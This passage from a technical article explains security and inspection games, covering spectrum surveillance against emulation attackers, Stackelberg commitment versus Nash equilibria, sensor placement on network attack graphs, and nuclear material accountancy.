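A heavier penalty looks extremely effective when the capture gain is tied to it. If the gain is fixed, raising the penalty hardly changes the number of attacks, and more of them succeed because the manager checks less often. Almost all the benefit on the left therefore comes from the larger capture gain, as it did with one channel.

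The right-hand side does show a small effect, from 16.1% to 15.4%. When the penalty is only 0.4, the manager has to check so often that checking channel 1 only after lone alarms is not enough. It must also check that channel after some double alarms, when it is less likely to find an attacker, so these extra checks are worthwhile only if attacks are more frequent. Once the penalty exceeds about 0.44, checking after lone alarms is enough and the effect disappears.

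The same effect becomes large when the manager is short of checks. Consider 16 channels like channel 1, with one attack and one check per frame. A manager that always uses its check can examine at most 23.8% of the alarms that attacks set off, slightly less than the 24.1% needed to deter the attacker at a penalty of 2, so the attacker attacks in every frame. If the penalty rises to 4 and the capture gain stays at 1, a rate of 14.4% is enough, and the manager needs to check only in frames with five alarms or fewer. In the equilibrium that treats all channels alike, the attacker then attacks in about 64% of frames. At a penalty of 10, the manager needs to check only in frames with three alarms or fewer, and attacks fall to about 51% of frames.

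So the advice is sound for a manager with too few checks to deter the attacker at the current penalty. A manager with enough checks would gain little or nothing from a heavier penalty alone, unless they can announce their checking rate and keep to it.

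## When the manager announces how often it will look

A manager that announces its surveillance rate and keeps to it changes the game, even if every payoff stays the same. The attacker now knows the probability of a check before deciding whether to attack. It still can't see the licensed user, the sensor's reading or what the manager will do this time. A tax office does much the same when it publishes its audit rate but not the names of the people it will audit.

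In a Stackelberg game, named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, one player (the leader) commits to a strategy before the other (the follower) chooses. The leader may commit to a mixed strategy, such as checking a random quarter of all disallowed readings.

### The strong Stackelberg equilibrium

Suppose that the manager announces a rate $s$, and let $g(s)$ be the attacker's response. The pair is a strong Stackelberg equilibrium if it meets three conditions. The attacker's response must be a best response to every rate the manager might announce. If the attacker has several best responses, it must choose the one that the manager likes best. And no other announcement may give the manager a higher payoff, once it takes the attacker's response into account:

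$$U_D\big(s,g(s)\big)\ \ge\ U_D\big(s',g(s')\big)\quad\text{for every rate } s'.$$

The rule about ties serves a technical purpose, though an attacker has no reason to favour the manager. The best announcement often leaves the attacker exactly indifferent, and without the rule the manager could get as close as it liked to the best payoff but never reach it. Korzhyk and colleagues point out that a leader can usually adjust its strategy very slightly so that the follower strictly prefers the desired action.

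A leader never does worse in this equilibrium than in a Nash equilibrium, because it can always announce its Nash strategy, and the follower then picks whichever best response gives the leader the highest payoff. Korzhyk and colleagues credit this result to von Stengel and Shmuel Zamir, who proved it for games in general.

An attacker who knows the announced rate doesn't have to work out the manager's payoffs, but the manager still has to know the attacker's payoffs.

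### A higher payoff with many more attacks

Ta and colleagues (2018) apply commitment to the emulation attack. They argue that the manager should move first because a rational attacker can learn to adapt to the surveillance strategy. They report that the manager earns significantly more this way than at a Nash equilibrium, and so is better protected against selfish attackers.

That inference holds only if a successful attack lowers the manager's payoff. In the payoff table that Ta and colleagues published in 2016, it doesn't, because the manager gets 0 when an attacker seizes an unchecked channel. The one-channel example shows how much this matters.

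With the numbers in the 2016 table, an attack is worth $0.52-2.16s$ to the attacker, which is positive as long as $s$ is below 24.1%. The manager earns $0.63s$ per frame if the attacker always attacks and $-0.026s$ if it never does, so the manager wants to be attacked. It also wants to check as often as it can without deterring the attacker, so it announces exactly 24.1%. The attacker is then indifferent, and under the tie-breaking rule it attacks in every frame.

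The manager earns 0.152 per frame, compared with 0 at the Nash equilibrium. Successful attacks rise from 22 to 547 per 1,000 frames.

This result doesn't depend on the attacker choosing to attack when indifferent. If the manager announces 24% instead, the attacker strictly prefers to attack, and the manager still earns 0.151. The manager in this model does best when attacks continue, like a fishing warden who is paid for each fine and so benefits from poaching.

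### Charging the manager for successful attacks

Now suppose the manager loses 1 whenever an attacker seizes a free channel and nobody checks. The best commitment changes completely, although the announced rate stays at 24.1%.

| With surveillance at 24.1% | Manager's payoff, 2016 table | Manager's payoff, with a loss of 1 per unchecked seizure |
|---|---|---|
| Both players choose simultaneously | 0 | −0.014 |
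| Manager announces the rate, attacker always attacks | 0.152 | −0.395 |
| Manager announces the rate, attacker stays out | −0.006 | −0.006 |

In the first row, the attacker attacks in 4.0% of frames under the 2016 table and in 1.9% with the loss included, because each check is then worth more to the manager. The figure of −0.014 is the manager's average loss from those attacks.

With the loss included, the manager prefers the last row, and the rule about ties now makes the attacker stay out. (A manager who didn't trust the rule could announce 25% and lose almost nothing more.) Deterring all attacks leaves the manager with a loss of 0.006 per frame, less than half its loss at the Nash equilibrium.

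The manager switches from inviting attacks to deterring them when the loss per seizure reaches about 0.29. The loss doesn't have to be large to change the manager's choice, but a table that omits it can't show whether commitment protects anyone.

With deterrence, the manager makes about 63 checks in every 1,000 frames and never finds an attacker. It would save money on any given day by skipping the checks, but attacks would resume if the attacker suspected this. The benefit therefore depends on the manager being unable or unwilling to stop checking. A surveillance budget set aside in advance might keep the checks going, as might a rule that an outside auditor enforces.

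Commitment also changes the effect of a heavier penalty. If the penalty doubles from 2 to 4, a committed manager can deter all attacks with a lower surveillance rate of 14.4%, which cuts the cost from 0.0063 to 0.0038 per frame. Under the 2016 table, with the capture gain fixed, the same change lowers the manager's payoff from 0.152 to 0.091, because the manager must now check less often for the attacker to keep attacking. A manager with those payoffs would be better off with lighter penalties, which is a good reason to distrust the payoffs.

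Researchers are still comparing the two equilibria. *Safeguarding ISAC Performance in Low-Altitude Wireless Networks Under Channel Access Attack* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2025) studies networks that serve drones and air taxis. The attacker leads by choosing how much noise to inject, and a legitimate drone and a ground station then adjust. In simulations, this gives higher utilities than a static Nash equilibrium. That order of play suits an attack whose effects the network can measure before it responds, whereas the radio manager knows only that a channel looks busy. Wang and colleagues also model signal quality and the age of the sensing data under attack, which are closer to what users care about than a payoff for catching an attacker.

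### Why the best commitment is easier to compute

Ta and colleagues report a reduction in computation, which arises because the manager no longer has to keep its own options equally good. It only has to find the best plan given how the attacker will respond.

This turns the problem into a short series of linear programmes, one for each of the attacker's actions, such as "attack channel 1". Each programme finds the surveillance probabilities that give the manager the highest payoff, subject to the constraint that the action is a best response for the attacker. The manager then uses the probabilities from the programme with the highest payoff. If no surveillance probabilities make an action a best response, its programme has no solution and can be ignored.

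In the four-channel game, the manager solves five linear programmes, one for each of the attacker's actions, and each has 48 unknown probabilities. The programmes have none of the either-or conditions that made the Nash problem hard, but they still grow as channels are added.

The same contrast holds for two-player games written as tables. Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr (2011), in *Solving Stackelberg Games with Uncertain Observability*, note that an algorithm finds the best commitment in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the table's size. Finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete, so it is as hard as any problem in a large class that includes the search for fixed points. A Stackelberg leader also doesn't have to guess which of several Nash equilibria its opponent has in mind.

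### When the announced strategy is also a Nash strategy

In the one-channel game, the manager looks at the same rate whether or not it announces that rate, but this is not true of many other games. In an example from Korzhyk and colleagues, the leader chooses a row and the follower chooses a column, and the leader's payoff is listed first.

| | c | d |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1; 1 | 3; 0 |
| b | 0; 0 | 2; 1 |

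Row a gives the leader 1 more than row b, whatever the follower does. In simultaneous play the leader therefore chooses a, the follower responds with c, and the leader gets 1. If the leader instead commits to tossing a coin between a and b, the follower is indifferent and chooses d, so the leader gets 2.5 on average despite playing the worse row half the time.

The right strategy for a defender in a game like this depends on whether the attacker can observe it. Korzhyk and colleagues looked for security games in which it doesn't. In their model, the attacker hits exactly one target, and guarding a target always helps the defender and hurts the attacker. The defender assigns each guard to a schedule, which is a set of targets that one guard covers together, such as an outbound and a return flight.

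The condition, called SSAS ("subsets of schedules are schedules"), is that a resource that can cover a schedule can also cover any part of it. When it holds, every Stackelberg strategy for the defender is also a Nash strategy, so the defender can use it without knowing whether the attacker is watching. The airport checkpoints in Los Angeles meet the condition trivially, because each resource covers a single place.

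The proof starts from the fact that, in simultaneous play of these games, the defender's Nash strategies are exactly those that minimize the attacker's best available payoff. Suppose that some Stackelberg strategy left the attacker with more than this minimum. The defender could then switch to a strategy that achieves the minimum, which would give the attacker's old favourite targets more protection than before. By removing a little protection from those targets, the defender could make the attacker choose them again. They would still have more protection than under the original strategy, so the defender would do better, and the original could not have been the best commitment. The subset condition allows the defender to remove protection from some targets without changing the protection of the rest.

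Without that condition the argument can fail. Korzhyk and colleagues give an example with one guard, who can cover either targets 1 and 2 together or targets 3 and 4. The attacker never wants to attack 3 or 4. The defender much prefers an attack on target 1 to one on target 2, but covering the first pair deters attacks on target 1 more strongly. The best commitment covers the first pair half the time, since any more would send the attacker to target 2, and it gives the defender 9.5. In simultaneous play the guard has no reason to cover targets that nobody attacks, so it always covers the first pair. The attacker then chooses target 2, and the defender gets −2. If the guard could also cover target 2 alone, the best commitment would give the defender about 9.67 and would also be a Nash strategy.

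Air marshals don't meet the condition, because they have to fly complete tours. A marshal could in principle travel one leg as an ordinary passenger. But Korzhyk and colleagues observe that the marshal would have to commit to doing nothing if that leg were hijacked, and the attacker would have to believe it.

This may not matter much in practice. Korzhyk and colleagues generated 1,000 random games with ten targets for each of many combinations of guards and schedules. With a single attack, the Stackelberg strategy failed to be a Nash strategy in fewer than 6% of games, and the failures disappeared as the number of available schedules grew. Because the payoffs were random integers, these results are evidence about typical games and may not hold for a particular airline.

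### An attacker who can hit several targets

The result fails much more often when the attacker can hit two or three targets at once, even if each guard covers a single target. A defender that commits can protect a target by persuading the attacker to go elsewhere. In simultaneous play the defender can't influence the attacker's choice, so it puts its guards where they reduce the damage most.

One of the examples in Korzhyk and colleagues has three targets, one guard and an attacker who hits two of them.

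| | Target 1 | Targets 2 and 3 (each) |
|---|---|---|
| Defender's payoff if guarded; if unguarded | −10; −11 | 0; −3 |
| Attacker's payoff if guarded; if unguarded | 1; 3 | 0; 2 |

An attack on target 1 does great harm to the defender, and guarding the target barely reduces it. The defender's best commitment is to guard target 1 two-thirds of the time and each of the others one-sixth of the time. This makes all three targets equally attractive to the attacker, who hits targets 2 and 3. In the Nash equilibrium, the attacker always hits target 1, which the defender never guards.

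In this game, a defender unsure whether the attacker is watching should act as if it is, though other payoffs could reverse this. The defender gets −5 from the best commitment if the attacker observes it, and −12.5 in the Nash equilibrium. If the defender uses the commitment strategy but the attacker isn't watching and plays the Nash strategy, the defender gets about −12.8. Wrongly assuming that the attacker is watching therefore lowers the defender's payoff by about 0.3, compared with 7.5 for wrongly assuming that it isn't.

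The radio game is outside this class for other reasons. The attacker can stay out, each check reduces the manager's payoff, and the manager chooses after seeing the sensor's readings. Those readings also cause a small, separate failure, even when only one attack is possible.

In the two-channel example, with a loss of 1 for each unchecked seizure, the manager must check 24.1% of the alarms that attacks would set off on channel 1 and 18.5% of those on channel 2 to deter attacks. It can divide these checks between lone and double alarms in any way, because the readings on the two channels are independent when nobody attacks, so every division gives the same loss. The manager loses about 0.016 per frame when it deters attacks, compared with about 0.039 at the Nash equilibrium.

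All of these divisions are Stackelberg strategies, but only the one in which the manager ignores double alarms is a Nash strategy against an attacker limited to one channel. A manager that announces its policy can choose one of the others. The obvious choice is to check every alarm at its single-channel rate, which also deters an attacker with two transmitters.

### A manager who does not know whether anyone is watching

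Korzhyk and colleagues propose a larger game for defenders who can't tell whether the attacker observes their strategy. Whether the attacker will observe is first determined at random, with probability $p_{\text{obs}}$ that it will. Without learning the result, the defender chooses a probability distribution over its possible actions. The attacker then moves. It knows the distribution only if it is an observer, and it never sees which action the defender draws.

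This is the Stackelberg game if $p_{\text{obs}}$ is 1 and the simultaneous game if it is 0. For values in between, the defender's best strategy may be neither a Stackelberg strategy nor a Nash strategy. But if a strategy is both, the defender can use it in an equilibrium of the larger game, whatever the value of $p_{\text{obs}}$. Changing strategy would not help the defender against an attacker who observes, because the strategy is already the best commitment, or against one who doesn't, because it is already a best response.

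The same reasoning applies to the radio manager with one channel. Its rate of 24.1% is right in both games, so the manager has no reason to change it when unsure what the attacker knows. With two channels and an attacker limited to one of them, the policy that ignores double alarms is also right in both games.

Where no strategy has it, the solution can be strange. Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr give a game where the leader chooses between two actions, U and D. The leader wants to be unpredictable unless the follower observes its probabilities, in which case it plays one of the actions eight times in nine. When the chance of observation is 99%, the only equilibrium is for the leader to toss a coin between two distributions, one that favours U and one that favours D. A follower who observes sees which distribution the coin selected, while one who doesn't has to treat U and D as equally likely.

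Their algorithm for such games starts with a few possible distributions and finds a Nash equilibrium in which the leader may use only those. It then computes the leader's best distribution against the follower's resulting strategy, adds it to the list and repeats until no addition helps. They prove that this takes a finite number of steps.

### An attacker who has seen only a few checks

The usual argument for commitment is that attackers watch the defence for long enough to work out its probabilities. A patrol car is easy to watch, but radio surveillance is hard to observe because listening leaves no trace. An attacker would learn about a check mainly by being caught. The manager might therefore have to publish its record of checks, and even then an attacker could only estimate the rate from a limited sample.

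*Security Games with Limited Surveillance*, by An, Kempe and colleagues, models an attacker that starts with a belief about the defender's probabilities, sees a fixed number of the defender's past choices, updates the belief by Bayes' rule and attacks the target that then looks best. The defender knows the initial belief and how many choices the attacker will see, but not when the attacker will be watching.

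More observations don't always help the attacker. In one example, the defender can guard one of two targets, worth 1 and 0.99 to the attacker, and loses whatever the attacker gains. An attacker who has seen a single choice attacks the target that was unguarded. The defender does best by guarding both almost equally often, and loses 0.497 on average. With two observations, the attacker sometimes sees each target guarded once, considers them equally likely to be guarded and attacks the more valuable one. The defender exploits this by guarding that target about 61% of the time, which lowers its average loss to about 0.47.

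The advantage depends on the attacker not knowing the true probabilities. Against an attacker who knew them, the defender would lose about 0.60 by guarding the first target 61% of the time. An and colleagues likewise warn that a strategy tuned to the number of observations could backfire if the defender has that number slightly wrong.

On the radio channel, limited observation hurts a manager that relies on deterrence. Suppose the attacker starts by considering every surveillance rate equally likely, then sees how the manager responds to 20 disallowed readings. If it sees $k$ checks, it estimates the rate as $(k+1)/22$. It attacks if this estimate is below 24.1%, which means it saw four checks or fewer. A manager that checks 25% of the time would deter a fully informed attacker, but 41% of attackers with 20 observations would see four checks or fewer and attack, leaving both themselves and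 the manager worse off.

To deter most of them, the manager has to look much more often. With a loss of 1 per unchecked seizure, its best rate is about 48%, twice what a fully informed attacker requires. The average loss is then about 0.013 per frame, only slightly below the 0.014 at the Nash equilibrium. If the attacker has seen 100 responses, the best rate is still over a third and the loss is about 0.010. These figures assume that the attacker doesn't revise its estimate once it starts attacking. A manager that wants the full benefit of commitment should therefore make its record as easy to see as possible, while keeping its next choice secret.

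Real attackers also decide how long to watch. Watching takes time and risks discovery, so an attacker may rationally stop while its estimate is still poor. In an initial report under the same title, An, Kempe and colleagues (2012) let the attacker choose the number of observations in advance, and each observation reduces the value of the eventual attack.

People may also misjudge the probabilities they observe. Pita and colleagues (2010) tested defence strategies on 218 people, who played 2,960 games under four observability conditions. The defender earned significantly more with strategies that combined a margin for error with an allowance for anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to an initial guess.

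*Risk-Averse Strategies for Security Games with Execution and Observational Uncertainty* (2011) presents *RECON*, an algorithm that allows for errors both in what the attacker sees and in how the defender carries out its plan. The paper shows that earlier strategies perform poorly when such errors occur.

A manager that relies on deterrence should aim well above the threshold. In the one-channel game, suppose the manager announces a rate of 25% but staff shortages reduce the true rate to 23%. If the attacker finds out, it attacks in every frame, and the manager's loss jumps from 0.0065 to about 0.41 per frame. Aiming for 30% would raise the loss to only 0.0078 per frame.

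## An attacker who crosses a computer network without seeing the sensors

A manager can deter a radio attacker because the attacker decides in every frame whether an attack is worth making. An intruder who has already broken into a company's network and is working towards a particular machine is harder to deter. Kouam and Rass (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers*, study a game in which such an intruder gains by reaching its target and loses only its progress when the manager catches it. The intruder gains nothing by giving up, so the manager can only try to intercept it before it reaches the target.

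This intruder is blind only in that it can't see which machines the manager has chosen to protect. It knows the network's layout and its own position, and it doesn't have to guess the sensor readings because the sensors in this model catch every intruder that reaches them.

### Steps, visits and unknown starting points

The game takes place on an attack graph, a map of the ways through a network. Each node is a foothold, such as user-level access to a computer. Each arrow is an exploit that leads from one foothold to another, for example to administrator access on the same computer or to a server. The graph has no cycles, and every path ends at a target.

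A small graph, invented as an example, has two routes from the entry E to the target T. The short route goes through A, and the long route goes through B and then C.

The manager visits at random times and protects $h$ nodes on each visit. The intruder moves between visits. If it completes $\lambda$ steps per unit of time on average and the manager makes $\lambda_D$ visits, the next event is a step, not a visit, with probability

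$$r=\frac{\lambda}{\lambda+\lambda_D},$$

and the chance of at least $n$ steps before the next visit is $r^n$. Kouam and Rass use two steps per visit in their experiments, so $r$ is 2/3. An intruder two steps from the target then has a 44.4% chance of reaching it in time, and one five steps away has a 13.2% chance.

The manager doesn't know where the intruder is and gets no alert before its next decision. It therefore treats every node except the targets as an equally likely position and imagines a copy of the intruder at each. This method comes from an earlier game that Rass, König and Panaousis introduced in *Cut-The-Rope*, where a check on the intruder's path sends the intruder back to an earlier node, like a climber whose rope is cut.

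The intruder's payoff is its probability of reaching a target between two visits, and the manager's payoff is the negative of that, so the game is zero-sum. Kouam and Rass describe this probability as the chance that at least one copy gets through, but they compute the average over starting nodes, which is the right figure for a single intruder whose location is unknown. The two can differ widely. In the small graph with no sensors and $r=2/3$, the copies at E and B succeed 44.4% of the time and those at A and C 66.7%, for an average of 55.6%, while the chance that at least one of four independent intruders gets through is 96.6%.

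### How the intruder chooses its route

In *Cut-The-Rope*, the intruder chooses its whole path in advance. Kouam and Rass let the intruder choose again at every node, which makes its problem a Markov decision process, a series of choices in which what can happen next depends only on the current state. The state is the intruder's node and the number of steps it has taken. When visits are random, the number of steps makes no difference, because the chance of completing another step is always $r$.

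Let $q(v)$ be the probability that the intruder assigns to a sensor at node $v$. Its estimated chance of success from $v$ is then

$$V(v)=\big(1-q(v)\big)\,r\,\max_u V(u),\qquad V(T)=1,$$

where $u$ runs over the nodes one step ahead. Working backwards from the target gives the best route from every node. On a path of $n$ steps without sensors, the formula gives $r^n$, as it should.

(The published transition rule says that an intruder who runs out of time stays put and tries again. Taken literally, this would let it reach the target for certain. The proof that accompanies the rule ends the round instead, and the formula here follows the proof.)

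### Three assumptions about the sensors

The manager's deployment, $x$, is the set of nodes it protects, and $W(\pi,x)$ is the average success of an intruder who follows the route plan $\pi$ against that deployment. Kouam and Rass allow the manager only pure strategies, so it picks one deployment and does not randomise.

If the intruder sees the sensors, the manager solves

$$\min_x\max_\pi W(\pi,x).$$

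This is a Stackelberg game in which the intruder learns where every sensor is, not just how often the manager looks. A linear programme gives the intruder's best plan for any one deployment. Kouam and Rass add the manager's choice to the same programme as a yes-or-no variable for each node, which makes it a mixed-integer programme and much harder to solve.

If the intruder can't see the sensors, Kouam and Rass assume that it considers every deployment equally likely. With $n$ nodes available for protection, it sets $q(v)=h/n$ at each of them and computes its best plan, $\pi^N$. The manager knows all this, tries every deployment against that plan and keeps the one that solves

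$$\min_x W(\pi^N,x).$$

In the remaining case the manager can't hide its sensors completely but can shape what the intruder believes, for instance by leaving misleading traces of its configuration. The intruder's belief is a random draw from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates sets of probabilities that add up to 1. The manager sets the distribution's parameters $\alpha$ through the hints it plants, but doesn't see the draw. It solves

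$$\min_x \mathbb{E}_{q\sim \mathrm{Dir}(\alpha)}\big[W(\pi^*(q),x)\big],$$

where $\pi^*(q)$ is the best plan for an intruder with belief $q$. No formula exists for this average, so the manager estimates it from a sample of beliefs. By the bound that Kouam and Rass give, 738 samples put the estimate for one deployment within 0.05 of the true value with 95% confidence.

### Results on three attack graphs

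Kouam and Rass tested these methods on two industrial robots and a practice network. They compared the methods with protecting nodes on a shortest path to the target and with protecting nodes at random.

The graph for MARA, a modular robot arm, has 9 nodes and 9 edges, with one entry and two targets. On this graph, the optimised deployments perform better than both rules and tend to place sensors at the nodes closest to the targets.

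The MiR100 is a mobile robot that moves goods around a site, modelled here as a graph with 16 nodes, 24 edges, four entries and four targets. All three assumptions about the intruder lead to the same sensor deployment because most entries have only one sensible route to a target. With a single sensor, even the shortest-path rule selects the best node, number 15. Every path from the first entry to three of the four targets passes through that node. With five sensors, the intruder succeeds 2.5% of the time against the optimised deployment and 16.7% of the time against the shortest-path rule.

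Unguard, a deliberately vulnerable imitation of a social media service, is larger, with 33 nodes, 57 edges, one entry and five targets. An automated tool made of AI agents produced its graph, and different agents produce different graphs, so an intruder may be using a different one. Four largely separate lines of attack run through the network, and no node lies on all of them. Here the three assumptions give three different deployments. Against the optimised deployments, the intruder's chance of success falls from about 37.5% with one sensor to 9% with five. Under the shortest-path rule, it is still 27.5% with five sensors, because the intruder moves to a parallel path. A database that lies on two of the lines of attack is among the most valuable nodes to protect.

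The advice to protect nodes near the target depends a good deal on where the intruder is assumed to start. A copy one step from the target is the most dangerous, and a sensor on its node removes it at once. In the small graph with $r=2/3$, a manager who knows that the intruder starts at E and will see the sensor should protect A, which leaves only the long route, with a success rate of 29.6%. If the intruder is equally likely to start at E, A, B or C, the manager should protect C, which gives an average success rate of 27.8%, compared with 35.2% for protecting A. A manager who has good reason to think intruders are still near the entry should therefore not assume that the published priorities apply.

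All these percentages apply to a single interval between visits. If the intruder had an independent 9% chance of reaching a target in each interval, it would have a 61% chance of reaching one within ten intervals.

### Being blind and being naive

Kouam and Rass assume that an intruder who can't see the sensors believes the manager picks nodes with equal probability, and keeps believing this while the real manager exploits it. They describe this case in one place as simultaneous play, but in a Nash equilibrium the intruder would work out how a sensible manager would place the sensors.

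The difference is clearest in the small graph when the intruder has plenty of time, so only a sensor can stop it. The intruder starts at E, and the manager can protect A, B or C but not E.

An intruder with uniform beliefs gives each node a one-in-three chance of having the sensor. It estimates a 2/3 chance of getting through on the short route and 1/3 on the long one, so it takes the short route. (Kouam and Rass treat the nodes as independent, which gives 4/9 for the long route, but the choice is the same.) The manager anticipates this and protects A, which is on the short route, so the intruder never gets through.

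If the intruder also reasons about the manager's choice and expects a sensor at A, it takes the long route. The manager would then do better to protect B or C, which sends the intruder back to the short route. No fixed pair of choices is stable, so both must randomise. The manager protects each route half the time, the intruder takes each route half the time, and the intruder succeeds with probability 1/2. The extra node on the long route doesn't affect this result because one sensor anywhere on a route blocks it.

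An intruder who sees the sensor takes the other route and always succeeds. The table below adds the same calculations for $r=2/3$, where the intruder is also less likely to finish the long route in time.

| Intruder | Manager | Success with ample time | Success with $r=2/3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinks every deployment equally likely | Always protects A | 0 | 0 |
| Works out the manager's probabilities | Randomises between the routes | 1/2 | 17.8% |
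| Sees the sensor | Protects one fixed node | 1 | 29.6% |

(In the middle row with $r=2/3$, the manager protects the short route 60% of the time and the intruder takes it only 40% of the time.)

With ample time, an intruder can guarantee 1/2 by choosing its route with a coin toss, whatever the manager does. The zero in the first row therefore comes from the intruder's mistake rather than its blindness. Kouam and Rass could not have used a Nash equilibrium without letting the manager randomise, because this game has no equilibrium with fixed deployments.

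If a manager relies on the mistake and always protects A, an intruder who guesses this will always get through, whereas randomising would limit the intruder's chance of success to 1/2. Protecting A is better only if more than half of all intruders are naive. If fewer than half are, the others can favour the long route just enough that intruders overall split evenly between the two routes, and the manager gains nothing from the naive ones.

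### Planting a false belief

The manager might hope to do better by planting hints. Kouam and Rass prove that a deployment chosen for a given distribution of beliefs does at least as well, on average, as the deployment for an intruder who sees everything. The proof requires the intruder's beliefs to follow that distribution.

The paper's worked example has two short routes, through B and C, on which the intruder succeeds with probability 0.80, and a longer one with probability 0.35. The manager can protect one node, and an intruder who sees which one it is succeeds with probability 0.80 regardless of the choice. A hint then makes B look slightly better protected than C. In the paper the intruder responds by going through B, but it should go through C, which looks less protected. If the labels are swapped, the example works, and the manager protects C and stops the intruder completely. But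 protecting C was already one of the best deployments against an intruder who sees everything, since all of them tie. The example therefore shows that a hint can help to choose among equally cautious deployments, which is a weaker conclusion than the paper draws. Tossing a coin to decide between protecting B and C would limit even a well-informed intruder's chance of success to 0.40 without any deception, provided that the intruder didn't see the result.

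In the two-route graph, deception and caution do conflict. With $r=2/3$, the manager could plant signs of a sensor at A and put the real one on the long route. An intruder who believes the signs never gets through, but one who sees the real sensor succeeds 44.4% of the time, compared with 29.6% if the manager had cautiously protected A. Deception beats protecting A if the intruder believes the signs more than a third of the time, and beats randomising if the intruder believes them more than 60% of the time. An intruder who suspects a trick can ignore the signs and randomise too.

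### Which intruder a manager should expect

Some evidence suggests that people hold uniform beliefs when they have no information about the probabilities. *Robust solutions to Stackelberg games* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2010) reports an experiment in which engineering students tried to steal treasure from behind one of eight doors, three of which had guards. Some students knew the payoffs on both sides but had no information about where the guards tended to stand. One defence strategy, designed on the assumption that these students would think all doors equally likely to have a guard, concentrated the guards on the few doors that would then look most attractive. Most of these students chose those doors, and the strategy was the only one in the experiment to give the defender a positive average payoff.

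Unlike professional intruders, those students had little practice and only a few dollars at stake. The assumption of naivety is also hard to defend within the model, because the blind intruder knows the attack graph, the number of sensors and the nodes where they could be. Since the game is zero-sum, the intruder also knows what the manager wants. An intruder able to solve its own decision process with that information could solve the manager's problem as well. Uniform beliefs seem more plausible for an opportunist, or for a simple automated tool that doesn't model the defence.

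Repeated visits make them even less plausible. The manager gets no feedback, so it faces the same problem every time and, without randomising, will normally protect the same nodes. An intruder caught at A and sent back to E has learned where the sensor is. In the two-route graph with $r=2/3$, a manager who always protects A defends the target perfectly until the intruder learns this, and then faces a 29.6% chance of losing it in every interval. A manager who draws a node at random each time keeps that chance at 17.8%.

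Kouam and Rass suggest that assuming the intruder sees every sensor suits an insider or a leaked configuration. For a fixed deployment, this is also the safest assumption because it gives an upper limit on the intruder's success, whatever the intruder knows. The Nash assumption fits an intruder who understands the network and the manager's resources but can't observe the current deployment. On a graph like the MiR100's, the manager may not need to choose between these assumptions, because all three published approaches agree there.

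### The cost of not randomising

Kouam and Rass restrict the manager to fixed deployments because randomised responses are often hard to implement. In the two-route example, this restriction doubles the probability that an intruder who knows the manager's strategy succeeds, from 1/2 against a randomised sensor to 1 against a fixed one.

More sensors can make the factor larger. Suppose the intruder has ample time and $k$ separate routes from a known entry, and the manager has $h$ sensors, fewer than $k$. A fixed deployment always leaves a route open, so an intruder who sees it always succeeds. If the manager instead picks $h$ routes at random, an intruder who can't see the sensors succeeds with probability $1-h/k$, even if it knows how the manager picks. The reduction is largest when the manager has one sensor fewer than there are routes. With five sensors, the probability of success falls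 from 1 to 1/6 if there are six routes, but only to 3/4 if there are twenty. If the manager has a sensor for every route, randomising gains nothing.

The widest gap here, a factor of $h+1$, matches a general result. Bertsimas, Nasrabadi and Orlin (2013), in *On the power of randomization in network interdiction*, study a player who removes a fixed number of links, $\Gamma$, from a network to reduce the flow through it. They prove that the best fixed choice can let through up to $\Gamma+1$ times as much as the best randomised one. They also show that randomising lets this player do as well as if it knew how the opponent would route the flow. Their bound doesn't carry over directly to an intruder with limited time and an unknown starting point, and Kouam and Rass don't compare their deployments with randomised ones, so the loss from using a fixed deployment on the Unguard graph remains unknown.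 The graph's four lines of attack suggest that the loss could be substantial when sensors are few.

Letting the manager randomise would also remove the need to choose between the Stackelberg and Nash models, because both then give the same answer in finite two-player zero-sum games, as Korzhyk and colleagues note. The manager could publish its probabilities without doing worse, as long as it kept each draw secret.

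The calculation is also feasible. *Two-Person Zero-Sum Games for Network Interdiction* models a smuggler who randomly chooses a path and an inspector who randomly chooses one link to watch, and solves the game in time polynomial in the size of the network. The problem is harder with several sensors, but Unguard has at most 98,280 deployments of five sensors, and the method for the unseen case already tries each one. Rass, König and colleagues (2023), in *Game-theoretic APT defense*, let the manager randomise its checks on the same two robots.

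The practical objection has some force when protecting a node means patching it or taking a service offline, but less when the manager only has to move a software sensor.

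## Choosing how sensitive the sensor should be

The network sensors in the previous section caught every intruder that reached them, and the radio sensor had a fixed false-alarm probability of 10%. In practice, somebody usually sets the threshold at which a sensor reports a signal. Lowering the threshold catches more real signals but also causes more false alarms.

Much of the theory of this choice comes from arms control. Dresher's *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (1962) studied an inspector who can examine only a fixed number of items or events, such as seismic events under a nuclear test ban. Later work allowed for inspection errors. The handbook chapter *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) treats the general inspection problem as a statistical hypothesis test extended with an opponent who chooses which hypothesis is true.

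### Material that does not add up

*Game Theoretical Analysis of Material Accountancy* (Avenhaus and Zamir, 1994) studies inspections of nuclear material. The inspector, who corresponds to the manager, works out how much material should be there at the end of a period by taking the starting stock, adding what came in and subtracting what went out. The inspector then measures what is there, and the shortfall is the "material unaccounted for". Measurement errors make this figure differ from zero even if nobody has taken anything, so the inspector raises an alarm only when it exceeds a threshold.

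The attacker is the plant's operator, which either behaves legally or diverts a fixed amount of material. In the simplest version of the game, the operator decides before anyone takes the measurements, so it is blind to the reading. It is also blind to the threshold unless the inspector announces it.

Suppose the measurement errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the diverted amount is $\mu$, and the threshold is $z$ standard deviations above zero. Then

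$$P_f = 1-\Phi(z), \qquad P_d=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sigma}-z\right),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. If the diverted amount is two standard deviations, a false-alarm probability of 5% gives a detection probability of 64%, and 1% gives 37%.

The payoffs below are those of Avenhaus and Zamir, with the inspector's first.

| | Operator behaves legally | Operator diverts |
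|---|---|---|
| No alarm | $0;\ 0$ | $-1;\ 1$ |
| Alarm | $-e;\ -h$ | $-d;\ -b$ |

Here $e$ and $d$ lie between 0 and 1, and $h$ is smaller than $b$. A false alarm hurts both sides, since an innocent operator has to undergo an investigation. A justified alarm is also a loss for the inspector, who aims to prevent diversions. Unlike the radio manager in the 2016 payoff table, this inspector never gains from a violation.

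### The best test for a given false-alarm probability

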